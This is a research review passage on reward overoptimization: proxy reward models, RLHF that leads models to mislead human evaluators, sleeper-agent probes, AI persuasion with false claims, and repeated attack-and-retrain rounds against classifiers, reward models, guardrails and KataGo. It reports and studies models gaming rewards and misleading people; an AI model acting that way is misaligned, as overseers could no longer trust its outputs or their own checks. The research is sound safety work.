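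Relative size cannot fully explain the early decline either, because under a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and did not decline early. The type of judge, or the way the researchers trained it, mattered at least as much as relative size.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists published trends with model size for many kinds of risk, and its entries on reward hacking disagree. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimization depends weakly on policy size, while an earlier study found that more capable agents often reach higher proxy reward and lower true reward. Most of the listed trends are based on two to five model sizes from one family.

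### Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide

A developer choosing an evaluator to train against would naturally pick the one that does best on held-out examples. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust, whatever their mix of size and training data. They found weak evidence for this hypothesis, which would support the developer's choice.

Later work counts against the idea that a more accurate evaluator produces a better policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, yet policies trained against them had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. Training against a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also worked better than training against a later version with 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little relation between the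 accuracy of a policy's implied reward and the quality of its summaries.

A toxicity classifier's benchmark score is the same kind of measurement. Wen and colleagues' BAD classifier did well on older examples of implicit hate, but that result didn't show how well it would work as a training target.

There is also reason to doubt the gold model in the story experiment. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, the ones the gold model rated higher won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The policies may have learned a template that both the gold model and the proxies rated highly, since the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. The graph would not show this kind of overoptimization.

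### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which rewards follow a bell curve. The policy's gain in gold reward can be at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how far the policy may move towards better responses. The second limits how well the comparisons can identify them. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), moving further can't raise the limit, and ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

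They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this maximum when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third were randomly reversed. Returns on extra data diminish severely, because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M grows from 600 to 300,000.

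For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. The derivation also explains a ceiling in the gold reward better than a fall. In the simplified model, a proxy that made ideal use of the comparisons would never lower the gold reward, so a decline means that the proxy has made an error that its data could have corrected. Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy and collecting human labels to future work.

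The logarithmic rule applies to adding more comparisons of the same kind. Adding examples that fill a coverage gap can help far more than the rule predicts, as it did when Wen and colleagues retrained their classifier on only 4,000 new examples.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

If proxies fail on unfamiliar outputs, an obvious remedy is to pause, label the policy's latest outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and a and b stay the same. The total gold reward is then

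R = d(a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

which is b · d · ln k more than a single round would give. With the illustrative a = 1 and b = 0.5, one round that goes as far as d = 7.39 ends with a gold reward of zero. Four rounds over the same distance would end at 5.1. The gain comes entirely from the b term, so new rounds would not reduce regressional effects.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller proxies. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new outputs in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, and the gap between proxy and gold had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every method.

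The formula partly predicts the diminishing gains, because ln k grows more slowly with each round. But it also assumes that each round continues from the latest policy, so that the distances add up. Wolf and colleagues got the most robust results when they instead reset the policy to its starting point each time and pooled the labels from all rounds. When they continued from the latest policy, it failed to recover from its early overoptimization. Iteration seems to have worked mainly by giving the reward model more data, and data closer to what an optimized policy writes.

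A real developer would have to get the new labels from people, who might miss the same faults as the reward model.

### The curve a toxicity experiment would have to plot

To show the same phenomenon with toxicity, researchers would need to reward a model only for low classifier scores and save it at many points during training. At each point, they would sample new replies and plot two quantities against d: the classifier's average toxicity score and the share of replies that annotators judge toxic when they can see the conversation. Overoptimization would mean that the classifier's score keeps falling while human-judged toxicity falls and then rises.

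A rising miss rate alone does not show overoptimization. In Wen and colleagues' low-score variant, the miss rate rose while toxic replies became much rarer, so that training would still be on the rising part of the curve in Gao and colleagues' graph. Welbl and colleagues' human ratings also improved along with the classifier's scores. Neither experiment reached a turning point, if one existed.

The full reward needs a different trusted score, the share of replies that annotators judge toxic and the classifier misses. The reward combines proxies for the attacker's goal, so overoptimizing it would lower this score and weaken the attack. Wen and colleagues' results with different KL penalties hint that the score rises and then falls as optimization increases.

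Human-judged toxicity might never start to rise when a model is rewarded for low classifier scores, because the model can avoid toxicity by writing bland replies or changing the subject. Annotators should therefore also rate the overall quality of each reply, including replies to harmless prompts about the groups that classifiers tend to over-flag. If those ratings rose and then fell while the classifier's score kept improving, that would also be overoptimization, caused by the classifier flagging harmless text rather than missing toxic text.

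The experiment would be expensive. Distinguishing a rise in toxicity from 5% to 8% by three standard errors takes about 1,200 replies at each point, so a dozen points with three annotators per reply would require over 40,000 judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a model as the judge, but a toxicity experiment can't safely do the same while models as strong as GPT-5.4 miss most of the subtlest toxic replies. The trusted model would miss the same kinds of replies as the proxy, and the curve could look fine for that reason alone.

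Repeating the runs with larger generators and the same classifier would test whether generators outpace it. If the turning point came at a smaller d for larger generators, their ability would be part of the cause. If it came at the same d, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the classifier's flaws would determine the turning point.

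## When the evaluator who is misled is a person

In the toxicity experiments, people supplied the reference labels and only software was fooled. But people also misjudge what models write, and training could exploit their mistakes as it does a classifier's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training made people accept many more wrong answers, although nobody had rewarded the model for misleading anyone. Other researchers later examined the study's code and found serious faults in the question-answering half of the experiment, so the programming half is now the better evidence.

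RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people's verdicts.

### Three rewards and two tasks

Gao and colleagues tracked two rewards, a proxy and a gold one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues distinguish three:

- True correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it takes experts without a time limit, or a thorough set of tests.
- Human judgement is the verdict of one person with limited time, which is what developers usually collect.
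- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and the only one of the three that the policy is trained on.

A policy that raises the training reward without becoming more correct has exploited the proxy. Developers can still notice this if they read the outputs and recognize them as bad. But if people have the same weaknesses as the proxy, their approval will rise too, and the model will seem to have improved.

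The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Of the four answer options, the researchers kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

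They tried two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments like these. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a third, so they built a reward by hand. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

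Both policies had 7 billion parameters. One started from Meta's LLaMA-2 and the other from DeepSeek-Coder. One group of evaluators consisted of 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The other group consisted of 10 students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

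### Approval rose and correctness did not

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, so it corresponds to the miss rate in the toxicity experiments. All figures are percentages except the change in approval, which is in percentage points.

| Training reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after | Change in approval |
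|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 | +6.0 |
| Questions, general | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 | +9.4 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. To keep the comparison fair, Wen, Zhong and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their sample included roughly 100 such problems per setting, so the standard error of each difference is about 7 percentage points. Even the smallest increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

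As with the held-out classifiers from 2023, the policy never received these people's verdicts during training. The people's false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points, while the held-out classifiers' miss rates rose by about 6 points on average. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and two of those classifiers had almost no room to get worse.

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. This is partly due to the scoring, which counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, and so as an error whenever that answer was right. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but probably also fewer correct ones. If about half the answers were wrong and people had treated the correct ones as before, a 24-point rise in false positives should have raised approval by about 12 points,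 but it rose by only 6.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. People used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. A test on the changes in individual error rates gave p = 0.003 for both question settings, but p = 0.049 for programming, which had only ten evaluators.

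By the definition used for classifiers, the policy outpaced these people, yet it got no better at either task. The 7-billion-parameter model misled teachers and editors about texts they could understand but lacked the time to read in full. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would take about five times the normal reading speed, and people without a time limit agreed on the correct answers without much trouble. The evaluators had the evidence in front of them but could only look at part of it. This is closer to an information gap than to the capability gap that scalable oversight is usually concerned with, where a system becomes too capable for its supervisors to follow.

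Judging by the evaluators' comments, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it argued for a wrong answer before training. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one programming example, the original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. The trained model's wrong programs were also generally harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, the kind of check that training had prepared the model for.

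As a control, the researchers trained policies directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 sampled problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. For programming, people's confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The control is less informative for the questions because its reward ignored the argument. The resulting arguments were unconvincing and often left people unsure, which keeps false positives low without helping people find the right answer.

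### Induced and unintended behaviour

Wen, Zhong and colleagues distinguish misleading behaviour that experimenters induce from misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally. Experimenters can induce it through the reward, the fine-tuning data or the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a "sleeper agent" to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. Behaviour counts as unintended if none of the three was designed to guide the model towards it. The distinction matters because researchers often study induced cases and hope their conclusions will carry over to ordinary training.

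One test suggests that such conclusions may not carry over. MacDiarmid and colleagues had detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its output. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning it scored a random flawed program above a random sound one 99.3% of the time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a similar probe, modified to improve it, on their own trained model, and it did little or no better than chance.

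The sleeper agent had learned two distinct ways of writing code and a cue for switching between them, so its activations probably differed a lot between the two. A small model that writes a wrong program may not represent the error internally, which would leave little for a probe to find. This explanation is less worrying than well-hidden deception, but either way, a method that detects induced misbehaviour can fail completely on outputs that mislead people.

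The 2023 toxicity experiment is an induced case, since both the fine-tuning data and the full reward favoured toxicity. Even the variant with an innocuous reward, which was based only on a low classifier score, started from the same toxic model. The retrained classifier caught replies from a model trained to be toxic, but unintended toxicity might look quite different, so the repair may carry over no better than the probe did.

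### A reward model that never saw the passage

The 2024 experiment may not be as clear an example of unintended behaviour as it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on it and found that their trained policies gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. They traced this to two features of the published code:

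1. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check whether an answer was correct, only whether the argument sounded plausible.
2. The policy received only the first 482 tokens or so of each passage. According to GPT-4o, this was not enough to determine the correct answer for 86% to 88% of the questions.

A policy in that position can learn to argue better but can do little to become more correct. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before it answered. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

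They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the exploitation of the proxy, but their results don't quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the fall also depended on the older model or the older prompts. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat could still be learning to persuade, though, and the 2024 paper had reported flat accuracy with rising approval. Restoring the text clearly made the largest difference to accuracy.

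The re-examination also leaves the paper's main measurement untested, because Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the repaired model's answers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, so it could rise even as wrong answers become rarer. Suppose it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. People would then accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions after training, compared with 24 before, even though each remaining error would be harder to spot. The toxicity generator rewarded only for a low score showed the same pattern, with a higher miss rate but fewer missed toxic replies.

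Wen and his co-authors replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. Real evaluators cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the passage imitates flawed supervision. Many developers also cut off long inputs to save computing power. The co-authors pointed out that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

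The reply is partly fair, since nobody asked for deception. But the paper presents its training as standard practice, and Chandna and colleagues object that it never mentions the missing text. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Few readers would have realized that the policy was given text the reward model lacked. The paper also classes an earlier experiment as induced because it used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked." A reward model that isn't given the text it is supposed to judge answers against is brittle too, whether or not anyone designed it to be hacked. The question-answering result is best read as showing what happens when the training reward has a severe information gap, and it is weak evidence of how much a competent developer's RLHF would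 mislead people.

The programming result has fewer problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read. But the critics did not retrain a policy on this task, and they doubt that these limits explain most of the effect. The reward was crude, but it was modelled on how people check programs, and it predicted their verdicts better than true correctness did. The result is statistically weak, because it depends on ten students and a p-value just under 0.05.

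Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. But they question how strong the incentive becomes when the feedback comes from annotators, whom a developer can select and give time to check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in separate experiments. After RLHF, the share of responses that received the evaluator's top rating rose sharply to over 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common in a test about marketplace products. In a test of political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% for selective use of true statements and for unverified claims to nearly 10% for weasel words. These figures describe the text, and readers may not be misled by it.

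### Persuasion and the limits of checking

Experiments on persuasion measure the effect on readers directly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, persuaded them more effectively than human persuaders with an incentive to succeed. It raised their accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. The reward gave quiz takers a reason to resist bad advice, but they still followed some of it. Unlike the human persuaders, Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, so people may learn some caution. Any deception was induced, because the experimenters chose which answer Claude argued for.

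Much stronger models have since out-persuaded far more skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than did debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions.

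Their explanation resembles the time pressure in the 2024 experiment. The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is too little time to check them all. The systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the systems' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

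People in this experiment seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If labellers are equally poor at noticing false claims, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn to reward confident detail whether or not it is true.

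That inference goes well beyond the experiment. The participants were there to discuss their opinions, not to check facts, and a change of mind about a policy is not necessarily an error. They were crowdworkers talking to strangers by text, and an annotator with a search engine and time to check each claim might do much better. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. This matters for politics but offers little protection in training, since a labeller usually judges an output within minutes of reading it.

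These AI systems had only been prompted to persuade. In an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also optimized models for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how much a conversation would change someone's mind, had a language model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from 12 replies moves the model by at most about 1.6 nats per reply, which is mild optimization. With open-weight Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

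The false claims seem to have been a side effect. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more claims and did not penalize false ones. This is closer to Gao and colleagues' example of a policy that pads its answers than to a policy that learns to lie, but readers get more false information either way.

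Size had a different effect from optimization. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, persuasion rose by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model, and the larger models' claims were more accurate. But a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version thought to be the same size, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed in training, so outsiders can't tell whether it optimized the newer version for people's approval.

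## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Retraining an evaluator on its failures usually fixes those failures, but a generator can then adapt to the new evaluator. Wen and colleagues repaired a classifier with 4,000 examples, and Kang and colleagues trained a defender in 2026, but neither model was tested against a generator trained against it. Other researchers have run repeated rounds of attack and retraining with hate speech, reward models and the board game Go. Most found large gains in the early rounds, but some failures persisted. In Go, new attackers kept beating a program even though it was far stronger than any human.

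### People against a classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had 20 trained annotators write text to fool a hate speech classifier. The researchers then retrained the classifier on that text and repeated the process, for four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on nearly 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. The annotators wrote both hateful text that looked harmless and harmless text that looked hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were made by slightly editing another entry to reverse its correct label, for instance by redirecting an insult from a minority to the local council.

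The error rates below are percentages. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among the people who checked the entries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Round | Hateful entries passed | Harmless entries flagged | All errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 64.6 | 54.7 | – |
| 2 | 29.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 35.1 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 31.7 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 0.52 |

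The overall error rate halved, but the miss rate on hateful entries stopped falling after the first retraining. All of the later improvement came from fewer false alarms. (The paper's text swaps the two kinds of error at one point, but the totals only work out with the columns as given here.)

Implicit hate, which Vidgen and colleagues call animosity, was among the hardest kinds to catch. The classifier missed 40.1% of it in the second round, 53.8% in the third and 44.5% in the fourth. Animosity also grew from 15% to 29% of the hateful entries, which raised the overall miss rate. But if the mix of types had stayed as it was in the second round, the overall miss rate in the fourth would still have been about 29%, almost the same as in the second.

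The classifier may have kept improving even though its error rate stayed flat, because the test kept getting harder. The annotators gained experience, and from the third round on they modelled their entries on real hateful posts. Scores on a fixed test set are more informative. On text from the fourth round, the four successive classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 61, 61, 75 and 76, so nearly all the improvement came with the third. Training on the third round's examples did not raise the score on that round's own test set, which was 77 before and 76 after. The training mix may partly explain this, since it repeated the second-round examples a hundred times and used the third-round ones only once. But the researchers had picked the proportions that worked best on held-out data.

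Four rounds are therefore too few to show whether this process converges. The classifier and the attackers may have been improving at a similar rate, or both may have stopped improving. Recruiting new annotators with the same training for every round would have distinguished these possibilities, because the attackers' skill would have stayed roughly constant.

The experiment measured false alarms, which Wen and colleagues did not do for their repair. On HateCheck, a separate collection of short test cases, the first classifier got 60% right and the last got 95%. The second recognized 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, so part of its improvement came from flagging more readily. The last recognized 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones. The edited entries probably helped, because they showed the classifier harmless text that closely resembled hate. The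 overall score of 95% probably overstates how well the last classifier works, because the instructions for the second round targeted many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

The classifier also learned the annotators' writing habits. After the second round, it did well on new text by people whose writing was in its training data, but substantially worse on text by other people. A classifier retrained on a single generator's output could have the same problem, and testing it on more output from that generator would not reveal the problem.

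The search for a classifier's mistakes can be automated, as it partly was for the ToxiGen dataset. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of safety evaluation that a toxicity classifier ran alongside the generator. At each step, the method weighed the continuations the generator rated most likely against the classifier's scores, which steered the text towards cases that are hard to classify. Several existing classifiers struggled to tell the toxic results from the harmless ones. This is an easy way to get material for one round of retraining, but the steering doesn't change either model, so it can't show whether a retrained classifier would hold up in a second round.

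### A superhuman program that loses to bad players

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, and won 99.9% of games against a version that played without looking ahead. A hard-coded rule stopped this, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it exploited an unrelated weakness. KataGo badly misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, and often fails to detect that it is about to lose them.

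The new adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 4,096 is more than enough for superhuman play. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. A human expert learned the adversary's strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

KataGo has a built-in evaluator, a network that estimates its chance of winning. In the games it lost, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often a single move before the capture. A less capable opponent had found positions that a superhuman evaluator misjudged with high confidence, though most amateurs would have seen the danger.

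KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training. By May 2023 the old adversary lost all 50 test games, even with KataGo searching only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the attacks and retraining for another year. The table shows each new adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits and the training it needed in GPU-days (one graphics processor working for one day). The first adversary was trained from scratch, and the others built on earlier ones.

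| KataGo's defensive training | New adversary's win rate | Additional GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2,223 |
| 5 months | 47% | 1,155 |
| 1 year | 65% | 1,098 |
| 1.4 years | 75% | 293 |

Between the last two rows, the developer trained KataGo on positions from the adversary that had won 65% of its games, which cut that adversary's win rate to 3%. The next adversary won 75% of its games after additional training. That training used less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or 9% counting the training the adversary inherited.

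The adversaries started with different amounts of inherited training, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the adversary in the third row had by chance settled on an unusually narrow version of the attack. Still, 1.4 years of defensive training had not closed the gap.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of their own, with a larger share of training games against the latest adversary. Every retrained version quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained on, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. But the final adversary still won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits. They trained a separate adversary that had not played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence helped most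 when KataGo searched more.

The original KataGo beat the ninth retrained version in 66% of games when both used the same amount of search, so training against attacks also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go. This is the nearest equivalent in Go to a classifier that catches more abuse but flags more harmless text.

The weakness doesn't seem to come from one particular network design. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games, again by exploiting rings.

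### How a Go program differs from an evaluator

Go should be easier to defend than text evaluation in several ways. The rules determine who won, so every lost game automatically gets a correct label. The attacker can only make legal moves. Playing well also doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks, whereas a toxicity classifier usually has to trade misses against false alarms.

Other differences favour the attacker in Go. A game is long enough for an adversary to steer towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, and a single blunder can lose the game. A toxicity classifier judges each text separately, and a text only counts as a miss if people still find it toxic. A classifier can also refer doubtful cases to a person, while KataGo has to move. The adversaries could query KataGo's network without limit during training, but a moderation service can limit how often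 anyone queries its classifier.

These differences make the win rates a poor guide to how often a text evaluator would fail. But a text evaluator may also perform excellently on average while having faults that any beginner can recognize, and thousands of corrective examples may only change the form in which a fault appears. The failure with rings looks like a coverage gap, which one would normally expect more data to close.

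### Reward models against an adapting generator

Large reward models have crude faults too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter generator to find answers that a target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. Human judges checked about 50 examples for each target and confirmed the mistake in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The largest model sometimes gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

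This doesn't look like a capability gap, since a model of that size can surely tell gibberish from prose. Attacks on the two larger models did not transfer between them, so each seems to have had its own faults. This helps a developer who checks one reward model against another, as long as the policy isn't trained against both.

Bukharin and colleagues tried the repair on 8-billion-parameter reward models. In each round they added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model in ordinary reinforcement learning kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. The repair didn't make ordinary judgements less accurate: the repaired model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard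 test, was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the standard model. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times the usual 224.

This is the most encouraging result for an evaluator, but the stopping rule is weak. The researchers stopped when their own method failed, and it can fail because the attacker got stuck. In the nine-round Go experiment, the adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against their targets. Those results didn't show that the targeted versions of KataGo were robust, because the ninth adversary later beat all of them.

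Ordinary policy training is a partial check on this, because it puts a different kind of pressure on the reward model. In that test, the retrained reward models delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained with the hardened reward models moved less per token from their starting point, yet a language model judge preferred their answers to those of policies trained with the ordinary reward model. This would be expected if the hardened reward models had fewer faults to exploit, although the judge could miss some of the same faults they do.

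Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and add a second evaluator to monitor it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and an auditor to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to recognize specific exploits. But it learned from a policy trained to find exploits, so it might be less useful against exploits that arise unintentionally. The probe that detected a sleeper agent's flawed code was of little use on the unintended errors in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

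### Classifiers that train alongside their attacker

Joint training can reach a point where neither side gains on the other. *FORK* (2026) describes four updates each for an attacker and a guardrail, a component meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. The attacker had five attempts at each task. After its second update, the guardrail cut the attacker's average success rate by 64 points compared with no guardrail. Later updates did not lower the average further, and it stayed between about 33% and 38%.

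The attacker gained 1.6 to 4.7 points each time it trained against the latest guardrail. With only 65 test pairs, that is one to three extra successes, which is weak evidence that the gap reopened. The plateau is clearer. Completion of harmless tasks stayed between 82% and 86% with every guardrail, so the guardrail's early gains did not come from refusing everything. But both sides had trained on the same pairs, so these figures don't show how the guardrail would do on new tasks or against a new attacker.

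A mathematical proof of convergence may sound like a way out. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a generator to rewrite labelled texts so that a safety classifier misjudges them, and retrained the classifier on its mistakes. The generator tries to maximize, and the classifier to minimize,

average of −ln p(y | x̃) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

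where x̃ is the rewritten text, y is the label of the original, p is the probability that the classifier gives to that label, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. Deng and colleagues prove that with a suitable β the two sides converge to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing alone.

Under the theorem, the contest settles at an equilibrium, but the classifier may still make many mistakes there. If the generator can turn a toxic text and a harmless one into the same ambiguous sentence, the classifier can at best estimate the probability that the original was toxic, and it will misclassify some of those sentences even at equilibrium. A real attacker can also ignore the KL penalty. Finally, the proof assumes that both sides can choose any probability distribution, which no network of limited size can do.

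The method produced a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters that beat guard models of similar size by more than 20% on average, and larger ones by about 10%, across safety benchmarks in four languages. This shows that adversarial examples make useful training data. Because the benchmarks are fixed, the result doesn't measure how the finished classifier would perform against another generator trained against it.

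### When a gap is only a maintenance problem

Spam filters and antivirus software have always needed updates, and few people regard this as a failure. An evaluator that needs regular retraining can still be useful if each repair makes the next attack rarer or harder, and if the repairs remain practical. If the gap between generator and evaluator reopens to its former size with the same effort each time, the case is closer to the general worry about supervision, because more rounds then bring no lasting improvement.

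To tell a gap that keeps reopening from routine maintenance, researchers would have to train a fresh attacker after every repair, preferably from a different starting point, and give it the same budget each time. They would record how often it succeeds, how much training it needs, and how many harmless outputs the evaluator flags. Tseng and colleagues came closest to this. Their results more closely resemble a gap that reopens, although the ninth version's resistance at high search levels is real progress. The reward model results look more like maintenance, but that reading rests on only two rounds and one method of attack.

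The computing power needed for repeated retraining also depends on who has to find the attacks. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. A moderation service can avoid most of this computation by waiting for users to find the faults and retraining on what they post. Some abuse gets through in the meantime, which a platform may be able to tolerate. Waiting is a much worse policy if the first miss can do serious harm.

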